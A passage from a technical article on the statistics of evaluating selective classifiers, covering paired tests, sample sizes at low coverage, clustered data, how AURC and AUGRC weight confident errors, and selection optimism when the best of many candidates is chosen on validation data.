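For 4 and 14 errors, p is 0.031. Treating the two accepted sets as independent samples would give a p-value of about 0.066 from the same data. The coin-toss argument is exact when the thresholds are fixed and the two true coverages are equal. If the evaluator takes the top 1,000 inputs by each score, the thresholds depend on the sample and the result is approximate.

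The test can't give a significant result with fewer than six unshared errors. Five errors, all from the same score, give a p-value of 0.0625, and six give 0.031. If two scores each accept 20 photographs, one must therefore make at least six errors, a measured risk of 30%, before the test can show that the other is significantly better.

For planning, let u be the expected number of unshared errors per accepted input. The required number of accepted inputs is then approximately

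- m ≈ 7.85 · u / (r₁ − r₂)²

In the example, u is 18/1,000, so m is about 1,413, and the exact test needs slightly more because error counts are whole numbers. At 5% coverage, this requires one test set of about 28,000 inputs, compared with two of 46,000 for separate samples. The saving depends on how much the accepted errors overlap. If score B accepts every error that score A accepts, u falls to 1% and m to 785. If the two scores accept no errors in common, u is 3% and m is about 2,355, but the evaluator still needs only one test set instead of two.

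Standard sample-size calculators can underestimate how many questions a paired comparison of two models needs. *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (Kotawala, 2026) gives an example in which the models have accuracies of 65% and 60%, their right and wrong answers have a correlation of 0.30, and the comparison needs 1,028 questions. A user might multiply the sample size per group from a calculator for independent samples by one minus the correlation. With three of the five formulas and tools that Kotawala examined, this gives 515, about half the right number, because the calculation includes the variance of only one of the two models.

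Kotawala also shows why a barely significant result is a poor basis for planning. On HellaSwag, a sentence-completion test, two language models' scores differed by 0.46 points on the same 10,042 questions. The p-value was 0.049 with a normal approximation and 0.054 with the exact test. Detecting a true difference of that size with 80% power would take about twice as many questions.

### The paired bootstrap and its weakness

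A paired bootstrap is an alternative to McNemar's test that also works when the two methods accept different numbers of inputs. The analyst draws n test inputs at random with replacement from the original n, keeps both methods' results for each input together, and recomputes the difference in selective risk. After 10,000 repetitions, the middle 95% of the differences gives a 95% confidence interval. If a method accepts a fixed number of top-ranked inputs, the analyst should rerank the inputs in every resample.

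The bootstrap gives misleadingly small p-values when the result depends on only a few errors. *Lost in the Request* (2026), a study of how the wording of requests affects email agents, therefore uses the exact test on its question-answering data. Across 114 comparisons of two conditions, the median number of items answered correctly under only one condition was 18, and in 20 comparisons the number was below 10.

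When there are few unshared errors, a bootstrap can give a much smaller p-value than an exact test. Suppose there are four unshared errors, all made by the same classifier. A bootstrap resample shows no difference only if it misses all four inputs, which happens with a probability of about e⁻⁴, or 1.8%. Doubling this for a two-sided test gives a p-value of 0.037, while the exact test gives 0.125. The choice of test hardly matters with hundreds of unshared errors, but at low coverage there will often be fewer than ten, so the exact test is safer.

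### When accepted counts or base classifiers differ

The shared errors cancel completely only if both scores accept the same number of inputs. *COVER* (Song, Deng and colleagues, 2026), for example, compares several scores for deciding which labels to accept from a classifier that assigns a sleep stage to each 30 seconds of an overnight brain recording. One score, Linear-BCE, learns to predict the classifier's errors. Another, FixedScale, adjusts Linear-BCE to raise coverage at a target risk.

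| Accepted by | Stretches | Errors | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both scores | 19,134 | 738 | 3.9% |
| FixedScale only | 2,321 | 244 | 10.5% |
| Linear-BCE only | 1,505 | 129 | 8.6% |

McNemar's test on 244 and 129 unshared errors would give a tiny p-value, but FixedScale also accepted 816 more stretches. The test would therefore show that FixedScale accepted more errors, not that it had a higher error rate. When Song and colleagues made each score accept the same number of stretches from every person, the gap shrank from 115 errors to 23, with 890 for FixedScale and 867 for Linear-BCE.

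Matching the counts is the simplest remedy. If the thresholds have to stay as they are, medical statistics has a suitable test. A diagnostic test's positive predictive value is the share of its positive results that are correct, and comparing two such values on the same patients is the same problem as comparing two scores on one base classifier. A patient is ill or healthy whichever test comes back positive, just as a prediction is right or wrong whichever score accepts it. Roldán-Nofuentes (2020), in *Compbdt*, recommends a method by Kosinski. In the terms used here, with m_S inputs and e_S errors accepted by both scores, it computes

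- r̄ = (e_A + e_B) / (m_A + m_B)
- C = [ e_S(1 − r̄)² + (m_S − e_S)r̄² ] / (m_A + m_B)
- T = (R̂_A − R̂_B)² / { [ r̄(1 − r̄) − 2C ] · (1/m_A + 1/m_B) }

and compares T with a chi-square distribution with one degree of freedom. The term C removes the variation that the two accepted sets share. In Roldán-Nofuentes's example of 871 heart patients, an exercise test was positive for 570 and a history of chest pain for 620, with 495 positive on both. The predictive values were 88.1% and 89.4%, and the p-value was 0.37. For the earlier example with 18 unshared errors, the method gives 0.017 where the exact test gives 0.031. It relies on large samples, so the exact test is preferable when the counts are equal and errors are few.

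If the base classifiers also differ, shared inputs no longer always cancel, because one classifier can be right where the other is wrong. An unshared error is then any input that one selective classifier accepts and gets wrong while the other rejects it or gets it right. Suppose that, among the 900 shared inputs in the earlier example, both classifiers are wrong on two and each is wrong alone on another four. The measured risks are still 1.0% and 2.0%, but the unshared errors rise from 4 and 14 to 8 and 18, and the exact p-value rises from 0.031 to 0.076. The comparison also no longer depends only on the quality of the score, since a more accurate base classifier can have a lower selective risk with an equally good score.

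The next table gives the sample sizes for telling 2% from 1% in each design. These sizes hold if the rate of unshared errors is the same at every coverage. At very low coverage, the two accepted sets may overlap much less, which would reduce the advantage of the paired designs.

| Design | Accepted inputs per method | Test inputs at 50% coverage | At 10% | At 5% | At 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
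| Separate samples (test inputs for each method) | 2,316 | 4,632 | 23,160 | 46,320 | 231,600 |
| Same test set, different base classifiers | 2,041 | 4,082 | 20,410 | 40,820 | 204,100 |
| Same test set, same base classifier | 1,413 | 2,826 | 14,130 | 28,260 | 141,300 |

### Labelling only the inputs that matter

Most of the inputs in these totals don't need labels. If the threshold is fixed, the evaluator can run the classifier on all the test inputs and label only the accepted ones. Measuring a 2% risk to within 1 percentage point takes 753 labels at any coverage. At 1% coverage, getting 753 accepted inputs takes about 75,000 test inputs, which may cost almost nothing if a hospital has an archive of unlabelled scans. If the condition is rare or every input requires a new laboratory measurement, the inputs are hard to get and labelling only the accepted ones saves little.

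A comparison of two scores on one base classifier needs even fewer labels. In the example with 1,000 inputs accepted by each score, the 900 shared inputs contribute nothing to the difference in risk. The evaluator can run McNemar's test with labels for the 200 unshared inputs, but would need all 1,100 labels to measure each risk as well. At 5% coverage, this comparison uses 20,000 test inputs and 200 labels. If the base classifiers differ, the evaluator also has to label the shared inputs on which their predictions disagree. Shared inputs with matching predictions still cancel, because the classifiers are either both right or both wrong.

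The saving depends on keeping the threshold fixed, because lowering it later brings in inputs without labels.

### Oversampling high scores

An evaluator who wants a whole risk-coverage curve needs labels at many coverages, but a simple random sample contains very few of the highest-scoring inputs. The evaluator can instead divide the inputs into bands by score, label a larger fraction of the high bands, and weight each labelled input by the inverse of its chance of selection. The estimated risk above a threshold is the total weight of the labelled errors above it divided by the total weight of all labelled inputs above it.

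Suppose an evaluator has 100,000 unlabelled inputs and can label 3,000 of them. The evaluator could label all 1,000 inputs in the top 1%, 1,000 of the next 4,000 and 1,000 of the next 45,000, giving them weights of 1, 4 and 45. The table compares this plan with random labelling, assuming true risks of 0.5%, 2% and 8% in the three bands.

| Coverage | True selective risk | Standard error, random labelling | Standard error, oversampling |
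|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.5% | 1.29 points | 0.22 points |
| 5% | 1.7% | 1.06 points | 0.36 points |
| 50% | 7.4% | 0.67 points | 0.77 points |

Oversampling makes the estimate at 1% coverage nearly six times as precise and the estimate at 50% slightly less precise. This plan has no labels in the bottom half of the ranking, so it can't estimate the risk at full coverage.

Leaving out the weights would bias the results because low-risk inputs would be overrepresented. In this example, the error rate at 50% coverage would come out as 3.5%, less than half the true 7.4%. But the weights make the estimate sensitive to single cases in the lower bands, where one error counts as 45. Exact binomial limits apply within a band if all its inputs had the same chance of selection, but they don't apply directly to a weighted total across bands.

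Oversampling is limited by the number of high-scoring inputs in the archive. If only 20 score above the threshold, the evaluator can label only 20. Collecting extra inputs from a source that tends to produce high scores, such as a hospital with unusually clear scans, would change the population, so the evaluator would be measuring a different risk.

### Repeated measurements from one patient or document

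All these numbers assume independent inputs, but several images from one patient or several questions about one document tend to be right or wrong together. If the accepted set contains k inputs from each patient, and ρ is the correlation between errors on two inputs from the same patient, the effective sample size, meaning the number of independent inputs that would be equally informative, is

- m_eff = m / ( 1 + (k − 1)ρ )

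With ρ = 0 every input counts as an independent one, and with ρ = 1 all the inputs from one patient together count as one. The next table applies this to the 753 accepted inputs needed to measure a 2% risk to within 1 percentage point, assuming a correlation of 0.3.

| Accepted inputs per patient | Accepted inputs needed | Patients needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 753 | 753 |
| 2 | 979 | 490 |
| 5 | 1,657 | 332 |
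| 10 | 2,786 | 279 |

Going from five accepted images per patient to ten requires more than 1,100 additional images and reduces the number of patients needed by only 53. If labels are expensive, the evaluator should recruit more patients and label fewer images from each.

The loss can be large in practice. Miller gives a standard error that adds up the products of deviations for every pair of questions in the same group, and applies it to language models' results on reading tests. On DROP, which has 9,622 questions about 588 passages, this grouped standard error was 3.05 times the ordinary one. Dividing the number of questions by 3.05² gives an effective sample of about 1,030 independent questions. On RACE-H, which has 3,498 questions in 1,045 groups, the ratio was only 1.10, so the effective sample was about 2,900, larger than DROP's.

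Clustering affects comparisons too. Kotawala looked at nine pairs of neighbouring models on the leaderboard of MMLU-Pro, a test with 12,032 questions. Four pairs were too close for the test to separate with 80% power. When the calculation allowed for correlation within the test's 14 subjects, the number rose to six.

Low coverage can reduce or increase clustering. If a classifier accepts 5% of images, scattered evenly across patients with ten images each, few patients will have more than one accepted image. But images from the same patient often resemble one another and get similar scores, so the accepted set may consist of nearly all the images from a few easy patients. An evaluator should therefore count the patients in the accepted set as well as the images. If 299 accepted images are all correct but come from only 30 patients, the upper limit on the error rate could be from 1%, if the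 images are independent, to 9.5%, if each patient's images are always all right or all wrong.

A bootstrap usually allows for clustering by resampling whole patients or documents with all their inputs. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) does this with paraphrases of the same question. Song and colleagues did it with the 20 people in their sleep study, where the difference in selective risk between FixedScale and Linear-BCE was 0.38 points. An analyst who treated all the 30-second stretches as independent would get a 95% interval of 0.20 to 0.55 points from Kosinski's method, and would confidently conclude that FixedScale had the higher risk. Resampling people gives an interval of −0.29 to 1.03 points, which is nearly four times as wide. Some of the extra width comes from the separate threshold that the researchers set for each person's recording.

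A single person can also account for most of a difference. When Song and colleagues compared Linear-BCE with a score that fuses the probabilities of two models, Linear-BCE had 164 fewer errors at equal accepted counts, and 107 of those came from one person. With only 20 people, even the resampled interval is uncertain, and the researchers call their intervals descriptive. Recording the same 20 people for more nights would add thousands of stretches but do little to show whether the difference holds for other people.

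## How summary scores weight the most confident inputs

A paper that compares a dozen methods can't print every point on every risk-coverage curve, so most papers reduce the curve to one number. The usual choice is AURC, the area under the risk-coverage curve, which averages measured selective risk over all coverages:

- AURC = ( R̂₁ + R̂₂ + … + R̂ₙ ) / n

Here R̂ₖ is the error rate among the k highest-scoring of n test inputs, and lower values are better. *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems* (Traub, Bungert and colleagues, 2024) traces AURC to a 2018 paper by Geifman, Uziel and El-Yaniv and lists more than twenty papers that report it. *Revisiting the Evaluation of Uncertainty Estimation* (2019) argues for AURC over AUROC, which measures how well a score separates wrong predictions from right ones. AUROC can mislead when the underlying classifiers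 differ, and it doesn't show coverage, which determines how many inputs need expensive review.

Averaging over the whole curve only partly solves the problem of noise at low coverage. In the earlier example of ten predictions, with errors in fifth, eighth and tenth place, AURC is 12.8%. If the most confident prediction is also wrong, the ordinary error rate rises from 30% to 40%, while AURC rises to 42.1%. If the extra error were in ninth place instead, AURC would rise to only 14.9%.

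### The weight of a single error

An error in k-th place belongs to the accepted sets of size k, k + 1 and so on up to n. It adds 1/j to the risk of the set of size j, and AURC divides the total by n. The same error adds 1/n to the ordinary error rate. Its weight in AURC, relative to the ordinary error rate, is therefore

- 1/k + 1/(k + 1) + … + 1/n = Hₙ − Hₖ₋₁

where Hₘ = 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/m is a harmonic number and H₀ = 0. Zhou, Van Landeghem and colleagues (2025), in *A Novel Characterization of the Population Area Under the Risk Coverage Curve*, derive this form along with its population counterpart. Let G be the fraction of the population that scores no higher than a given input. The classifier accepts that input at every coverage c from 1 − G upwards, and the input makes up a share of the accepted set proportional to 1/c. Integrating 1/c from 1 − G to 1 gives the population weight:

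- −ln(1 − G)

Both versions average to 1 over all inputs, so AURC is the ordinary error rate with weight moved from low-scoring inputs to high-scoring ones.

Traub and colleagues proposed AUGRC, the area under the generalized risk-coverage curve, as a replacement. It averages the share of all inputs that are both accepted and wrong, so the denominator is n at every point on the curve. An error in k-th place has weight (n − k + 1)/n. Their appendix mistakenly prints n − k − 1, which would give an error in last place a negative weight. The table shows both sets of weights for 1,000 test inputs.

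| Place of the error in the ranking | Weight in AURC | Weight in AUGRC |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7.49 | 1.00 |
| 10 | 4.66 | 0.99 |
| 100 | 2.31 | 0.90 |
| 500 | 0.69 | 0.50 |
| 900 | 0.11 | 0.10 |

AUGRC weights average about one half, so it is fairer to compare ratios of weights than the weights themselves. An error on the top input counts nearly eleven times as much as one at the median under AURC, and twice as much under AUGRC. The top weight in AURC grows with the test set, roughly as ln n + 0.58, and reaches 9.8 for 10,000 inputs. The effect of a single error there on the average still shrinks, from 0.75 percentage points with 1,000 inputs to 0.10 with 10,000.

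### Why the noise survives the averaging

Averaging points on a risk-coverage curve removes less noise than averaging independent values would, because each accepted set contains all the smaller ones and neighbouring points are therefore strongly correlated. If errors are unrelated to the ranking, the measured risks at 10% and 20% coverage have a correlation of 0.71.

When the ranking is random, each input is wrong with probability r whatever its place. Jürgens and colleagues note that selective risk then equals the overall error rate at every coverage, so AURC averages r. The variance of either score is r(1 − r)/n times its average squared weight, which is 2 for AURC (the integral of ln²(u) from 0 to 1) and 1/3 for AUGRC (the integral of u² over the same range).

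| Measure | Mean | Variance | Variance divided by squared mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary error rate | r | r(1 − r)/n | (1 − r)/(rn) |
| AURC | r | 2r(1 − r)/n | 2 times the above |
| AUGRC | r/2 | r(1 − r)/(3n) | 4/3 times the above |

With 1,000 inputs and an error rate of 8%, the relative standard error is 10.7% for the ordinary error rate, 15.2% for AURC and 12.4% for AUGRC. The standard error of AURC is about sixteen times what it would be if the 1,000 points on the curve were independent. The most confident tenth of the inputs accounts for 60% of the variance of AURC and 27% of the variance of AUGRC.

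A factor of two is small compared with the factor of fifty by which the variance of selective risk at 2% coverage exceeds that of the ordinary error rate. But AURC is more precise mainly because it includes the risk at other coverages. Only 2% of the points in the average lie at or below 2% coverage, so AURC can be precise even when the risk there is almost unknown.

### What a good ranking changes

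A useful confidence score ranks most errors near the bottom, which changes these factors. When errors are rare, the variance divided by the squared mean is proportional to the average squared weight of an error divided by the square of its average weight. The next table gives this relative variance for three patterns of errors, as a multiple of the relative variance of the ordinary error rate.

| Where the errors fall | AURC | AUGRC |
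|---|---|---|
| Evenly through the ranking | 2.0 | 1.3 |
| Error rate rising steadily from zero at the top | 2.0 | 1.5 |
| 95% in the bottom fifth, 5% evenly through the ranking | 5.0 | 2.0 |

The last row is the most realistic for a good classifier tested on data with a few wrong labels. In that row, the classifier makes 100 errors on 10,000 inputs, and five of those errors could fall anywhere in the confidence ranking. Those five account for a third of the expected AURC and 87% of its variance. AUGRC is less affected, but they still account for 57% of its variance.

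Excess AURC, also from the 2018 paper, is the AURC minus that of a perfect ranking, which places every correct prediction above every error. This barely affects the noise, because the subtracted amount depends only on the number of errors and is small (0.33% at an error rate of 8%). Traub and colleagues point to earlier work showing that excess AURC still depends on the classifier's accuracy, although its inventors intended it to isolate the quality of the ranking.

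### Bias, and a convergence rate

Zhou and colleagues examine how well AURC from a finite sample estimates AURC in the population. The sample weights are biased because the largest is Hₙ, while the population weight, −ln(1 − G), has no upper limit. They are also least precise for the highest-scoring inputs. The highest-scoring of 1,000 inputs has a sample weight of 7.5, but its true weight varies around that figure with a standard deviation of 1.3, since the input's exact place in the population is unknown. At the median, the standard deviation is about 0.03.

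Bias in individual weights may bias AURC only slightly. If errors are unrelated to rank, AURC has no bias. If the error rate rises steadily from zero for the most confident input, AURC is too high by a fraction 2/(n + 1) of its true value, where n is the number of inputs. This is 22% for 8 inputs, 1.6% for 128 and 0.2% for 1,024.

They took already trained classifiers, split each test set randomly into batches of 8, 16, 32 and so on up to 1,024 inputs, and compared AURC in the batches with AURC on the full test set. They also tried the SELE loss, which Franc, Prusa and Voracek had proposed in *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* (2021) as a substitute for AURC that is easier to train with. When each prediction is scored only as right or wrong, SELE is the same sum as AUGRC.

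| Test data | Classifiers | AURC from batches, as batches grew | SELE as an estimate of AURC |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 (small photographs) | Image networks, five trained copies of each | Average absolute error fell consistently | Error did not always fall, and sometimes rose |
| ImageNet (larger photographs) | Four image transformers | Mean squared error fell | Did not converge |
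| Amazon Reviews (star ratings from text) | Four language models | Approached the full-test value | Stayed too low |

AUGRC measures a different quantity and isn't meant to estimate AURC, so SELE's failure doesn't count against it. That failure does, however, rule out converting between AUGRC and AURC. Franc and colleagues argued that AURC is never more than twice SELE, but Zhou and colleagues refute this with an example of five inputs in which only the most confident one is wrong. That input's weight in AURC is 2.28, which is more than twice its SELE weight of 1.

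The experiments treat the full test set as the population, so they measure how much results on a batch differ from those on the test set, but do not show how much the test set results differ from the true values. According to the variance formula, if errors are unrelated to rank and the error rate is 8%, the standard error of AURC is 154% of its value for a batch of 8, 42% for 128 and 15% for 1,024. Except in the smallest batches, noise is a much bigger problem than bias.

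The paper's main theorem gives a convergence rate of √(ln n / n), an upper limit on the total error that falls more slowly than 1/√n. The proof splits the total error into the error from estimating the weights and the ordinary sampling error of an average. The sampling error falls as 1/√n, and the logarithm comes from the limit on the error from estimating the weights. The abstract that Zhou and colleagues published with the conference proceedings gives the same rate as the theorem, but one printing of the abstract has the n outside the square root, which would make the error fall faster than ordinary sampling error can.

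The logarithm is unnecessary when each prediction is scored only as right or wrong. The typical error in the k-th weight is about 1/√k, and averaging this over all n places gives about 2/√n. Both parts therefore fall as 1/√n, as in the variance formula above, so halving the noise in AURC requires four times as many test inputs.

### The case for AUGRC

Traub and colleagues object to AURC on grounds of meaning more than noise. They want a summary that improves whenever the classifier's accuracy or its ranking improves while the other stays fixed, with the quality of a ranking judged by how many swaps separate it from a perfect one. AUGRC meets this requirement, because in the population

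- AUGRC = (1 − AUROC) · a(1 − a) + ½(1 − a)²

where a is accuracy at full coverage and AUROC is the probability that a random wrong prediction scores below a random right one. In words, AUGRC is half the probability that, of two inputs drawn at random, either both are wrong, or one is wrong and outscores the one that is right.

Suppose a classifier makes ten predictions, three of them wrong, and two confidence scores rank them from most to least confident. The first score puts the errors in places 1, 9 and 10, and the second puts them in places 5, 7 and 8. Both rankings are the same number of adjacent swaps from perfect, and both have an AUGRC of 13%. AURC is 32% for the first and 17% for the second, so it favors the second. A user who accepts the top four predictions would also do better with the second score, which gives no errors, while the first gives one. A user who accepts the top eight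 would do better with the first, which gives one error instead of three.

Traub and colleagues found the same effect on CIFAR-10, where they compared DG-Res, a score from a network trained with an option to abstain, with MCD-PE, which averages many randomly perturbed runs of a network. DG-Res had higher accuracy and a better AUROC, but MCD-PE had the better AURC. The cause was a few high-scoring errors. Of the 446 errors DG-Res made, four, all within roughly the top 27% of the ranking, produced the first peaks in its risk curve. For both scores, the highest-ranked errors were on ambiguous or wrongly labelled images, so AURC was partly measuring mistakes in the test labels.

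Switching from AURC to AUGRC changed the top three of 13 scores on five of six datasets. To check whether chance in the test data had caused this, Traub and colleagues ranked the scores on 500 bootstrap samples per dataset and ran a signed-rank test on each pair of scores, correcting for multiple comparisons. By this test, the rankings were stable under both AURC and AUGRC.

The test is weaker than it sounds, because the 500 samples all come from one test set and the analyst decides how many to draw. With 500 samples, a difference of about a sixth of its own standard error can pass even the strictest corrected threshold. The experiment therefore shows that the two summaries order the same results differently, but not that either order would recur on a new test set. Traub and colleagues themselves advise caution about picking a single best score from the rankings.

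### Whether confident errors should count for more

A safety-minded user may want a summary score that weights confident errors heavily. Herzog, Eusebi and Cavallaro (2025), in *On the Reliability and Stability of Selective Methods in Malware Classification Tasks*, study Android malware detectors that refer uncertain cases to analysts. A wrong prediction with a high confidence score never reaches an analyst, so they chose excess AURC as their main summary because it emphasises such errors, whereas AUGRC gives low coverage less weight. The choice made only a moderate difference in their data, where the two scores' rankings of methods had a rank correlation of 0.91.

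Their own deployment doesn't quite fit the argument. It is meant to refer 400 apps a month, on average 11.7% of arrivals, so it accepts roughly 88%. At that coverage, an error on the most confident input and an error halfway down the ranking both go unreviewed by the analysts and do the same harm, yet AURC counts the first many times more. The extra weight makes sense if the operator might tighten the threshold a great deal, because then only the errors near the top would still be accepted.

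AURC is the expected error rate per accepted input for a user whose coverage is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100%. AUGRC is the expected share of all inputs that become undetected errors for the same user. Few real users have coverage that varies this way. Someone who will accept 5% of inputs needs the selective risk at 5% coverage, and neither summary gives it. *Not Just How Much, But Where* (2026), a study of uncertainty by class, describes a policy that has a favourable area because it does better at 50% to 70% coverage, although it does worse at the 80% operating point.

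A high weight also does not mean that an error is serious. *UtilityBench* (2026) proves that two systems with the same sequence of right and wrong answers always have the same AURC, even if one ranks its serious mistakes much higher. The same is true of AUGRC when it counts only right and wrong, although Traub and colleagues designed it to accept other measures of error.

Reporting the area under the risk-coverage curve (AURC) together with the risk at specific coverages avoids much of the dispute. *ShiftGuard* reports both, giving the risk at 50%, 70%, 80% and 90% coverage, but these figures leave out the low coverages where AURC puts its largest weights.

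### Intervals, ties and the range of the average

Some recent papers give intervals for these areas or similar measures. *Not Just How Much, But Where* uses 200 bootstrap resamples, which leaves only five in each tail of a 95% interval, so the endpoints are noisy. *Operadic consistency* (2026), on reasoning failures in language models, uses 2,000 resamples for the area under the accuracy curve. *From Confidence Scores to Decision Consequences* (2026), on detecting an irregular heartbeat, uses 1,000 paired resamples of 15,377 test observations to compare areas under a cost-coverage curve. Albzour and Lam instead report the mean and standard deviation of AURC over their five rounds of testing.

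Comparing two scores on the same inputs reduces noise less for AURC than for the error rate at a fixed coverage, where errors that both scores accept cancel. In AURC, a shared error cancels only if both scores give it the same rank. Among 1,000 inputs, an error ranked first by one score and tenth by the other contributes 0.28 percentage points to the difference in AURC.

The bootstrap also misses some of the uncertainty at the top of the ranking, because it can't produce an error that the sample doesn't contain. Suppose the top 50 of 1,000 inputs have a true error rate of 1%. About 60% of samples will have no errors among those 50, so every resample of those inputs will be free of errors too. A single error there would add about 0.4 points to AURC on average, and the bootstrap interval doesn't include that possibility.

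Tied confidence scores can affect a summary score as much as sampling does. If 50 of 1,000 inputs share the top confidence and one is wrong, that error's weight can range from 3.0 to 7.5, depending on how the software orders the tied inputs. Both *ShiftGuard* and Herzog and colleagues average over all possible orders, which gives a weight of 4.0.

The range of coverages included in the average affects both the AURC and its noise. *Chain-of-Thought Entropy as a Reliability Signal* (2026), a reproduction of an earlier study of language models, found that the original did not state its range. With 300 problems and 63% accuracy, a perfect ranking would have an AURC of about 0.08 over the full curve and 0.01 if the average stopped at 73.7% coverage. The original reports 0.068, which matches neither value.

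Stopping at 73.7% coverage also raises the variance factor for AURC from 2 to 2.7 when errors are unrelated to rank, because low coverages then make up more of the average. Averaging from 10% to 100% coverage instead lowers the factor from 2 to about 1.65, because no error can then have a weight above 2.6. An evaluator who has no use for coverages below 10% can leave them out without losing anything.

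## Why the best validation result tends to worsen on test data

The error limits and sample sizes so far apply to a classifier, score and threshold that the evaluator fixed before seeing any labels. In practice, developers usually try many versions on a validation set and keep the one with the best result. On average, that result is better than the chosen version's performance on new data, even if everyone followed the rules, and the difference is largest when each version accepts only a few inputs.

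### How choosing turns noise into bias

A candidate's measured risk on the validation set is its true risk plus noise:

- R̂ⱼ = rⱼ + noiseⱼ

For any one candidate, the noise averages zero over repeated validation sets. But a candidate can have the lowest validation risk because its true risk is low or because its noise happened to be negative, and usually both contribute. The selected candidate's noise is therefore negative on average. The noise on a fresh test set is independent of the selection, so it averages zero, and the measured risk tends to rise even though the classifier hasn't changed. The expected size of this rise is the selection optimism.

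If M candidates all have true risk r and their noise is independent and roughly normal, then

- selection optimism ≈ SE · √(2 ln M) = √( r(1 − r) / (cn) ) · √(2 ln M)

where c is the coverage and n the size of the validation set. The factor √(2 ln M) is too high unless M is very large. Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, give the exact multiples of the standard error as 1.03 for 4 candidates and 1.77 for 16, where the formula gives 1.67 and 2.35. For 20 candidates the exact multiple is 1.87.

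Coverage affects the result more than the number of candidates does. Increasing the number of candidates from 20 to 1,000 raises the exact multiple from 1.87 to 3.24, which makes the optimism 1.7 times as large. Reducing coverage from 100% to 4% at the same true risk makes both the standard error and the optimism five times as large.

### Twenty candidates of equal quality

Suppose 20 independent candidates all have a true risk of 5%, and the evaluator judges each on 40 accepted validation inputs. One candidate gets all 40 right with probability 0.95⁴⁰, or 12.9%. The chance that at least one of the 20 does so is

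- 1 − (1 − 0.129)²⁰ ≈ 94%

So the evaluator will almost always find a candidate with no errors on the validation data, and on average will find two or three. Whichever one the evaluator picks, its expected error rate on test data is 5%.

The next table repeats the exercise for a validation set of 1,000 images at three coverages, keeping the true risk at 5% throughout.

| Coverage | Accepted inputs | Standard error | Winner's measured risk, on average | Winner's expected test risk |
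|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4% | 40 | 3.4 points | 0.2% | 5% |
| 20% | 200 | 1.5 points | 2.4% | 5% |
| 100% | 1,000 | 0.7 points | 3.8% | 5% |

With 1,000 accepted inputs, making no errors is practically impossible, and the optimism shrinks to 1.2 points. The normal approximation works well there with the exact multiple of 1.87, which gives 1.3 points. It fails at 40 accepted inputs because the same multiple gives 6.4 points, while the measured risk can only fall by 5 points before it reaches zero.

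An ordinary confidence limit doesn't correct for choosing the best of several candidates. With 59 accepted inputs and no errors, the exact 95% upper limit is just below 5%, so it excludes the true risk of 5% in this example. A single candidate produces this misleading result 4.8% of the time, which is within the 5% that the confidence level allows. With 20 candidates, the chance that at least one produces it is 63%.

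Neufeld, Perry and Witten (2026), in *Inference conditional on selection*, simulated the same problem with normally distributed results. When no candidate was better than the others, an ordinary 90% confidence interval around the winner's result contained the winner's true value in under 1% of 2,000 simulated datasets. When one candidate was clearly the best, the interval contained the true value 89% of the time, because the same candidate won nearly every time and so the choice hardly depended on luck.

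The error is worst when the wrong candidate wins. In another of their simulations, one candidate's true value was four standard errors above all the rest. The ordinary interval contained the winner's true value 94% of the time when this candidate won, and never when another one did. Widening every interval to allow for the number of candidates raised the overall figure to 98%, but it was still only 81% when the wrong candidate won.

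### When some candidates really are better

Equal candidates are the worst case. If the true risks differ, the validation ranking carries some information, and the winner's lead over the average candidate is partly real. With roughly normal noise and normally distributed true risks, the real share is

- variance of the true risks / (variance of the true risks + SE²)

Suppose the true risks of the 20 candidates vary around 5% with a standard deviation of 1 point. About 68% of the winner's measured lead is real with 1,000 accepted inputs, and about 30% with 200. Choosing the candidate with the lowest validation risk is still sensible, since nothing else in the data points to a better one. But the evaluator shouldn't report that validation risk as the candidate's error rate.

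Hu and Tang measured this with language models that rewrite their own instructions. In each round, a model proposed four new versions of its instructions, scored them on a small set of selection questions, and kept the best one if it beat the current version. Hu and Tang also scored instructions on 600 questions not used for selection. With 16 selection questions, only 1% to 51% of the winning version's measured lead over the other versions was real, depending on the model and task.

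The loops reused the same selection questions for up to 20 rounds, so chance gains in the score accumulated. In a pre-registered study with eight runs in each of four settings, the final selection score exceeded accuracy on the 600 questions by 13 to 20 points with 16 selection questions, and by 1 to 5 points with 256. On one task, sorting bank customers' queries, the reported gain with 16 questions was 12.5 points, while real accuracy fell by 0.6 points. These models answered every question, but a selective classifier with 2% coverage on 800 validation inputs is also evaluated on only 16 of them, which provide about as much information.

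### Similar candidates share their luck

In practice, candidates are rarely independent. *When the Winner's Curse Protects* (Chen and Li, 2026) notes that versions of a language model trained from the same base often succeed and fail on the same items. *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* (Mania, Miller and colleagues, 2019) shows that image classifiers built for the ImageNet benchmark agree in their predictions far more than their accuracies alone would imply. The paper proves that this similarity limits overfitting from repeated use of one test set, and offers it as a reason why popular benchmarks have stayed useful for so long.

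Noise shared by all candidates, such as an unusually easy batch of images, moves every result by the same amount and doesn't affect which one is selected. Only the remaining noise creates optimism. If the noise in every two candidates' results has correlation ρ, the optimism is multiplied by √(1 − ρ). With ρ = 0.8, 20 candidates produce about as much optimism as three independent ones. The shared noise still makes the selected result less precise, but is as likely to raise the measured risk as to lower it.

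Low coverage can remove much of this protection. If two scores rank the predictions of the same base classifier, and the error rate is the same on the inputs they both accept as on the others, the correlation between their measured risks equals the fraction of accepted inputs they share. Two scores that each accept 90% of the inputs must share at least eight ninths of their accepted inputs. At 4% coverage they may share hardly any, and 20 scores could accept 20 separate sets of 40 images from a validation set of 1,000. Lower coverage can therefore make the candidates' results more independent as well as noisier.

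### Taking the largest coverage that meets a target

Many developers search over thresholds instead of comparing risks at a fixed coverage. They set a target error rate and take the largest coverage at which the measured risk meets it. This rule tends to select dips in the curve. In the earlier example of ten predictions, a target of 15% would select 70% coverage, where the measured risk dips to 14%, perhaps by chance.

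Suppose, as an extreme case, that a score is useless, so the true risk is 5% at every coverage, and that the target is 2%. About 95% of the time, the rule still finds a threshold that appears to meet the target on a validation set of 1,000 inputs, because a threshold that accepts only the highest-scoring input meets it if that input is classified correctly. The chosen threshold accepts fewer than 40 inputs in most samples, but 40 or more in nearly a third. The expected test error is 5% whichever threshold is chosen.

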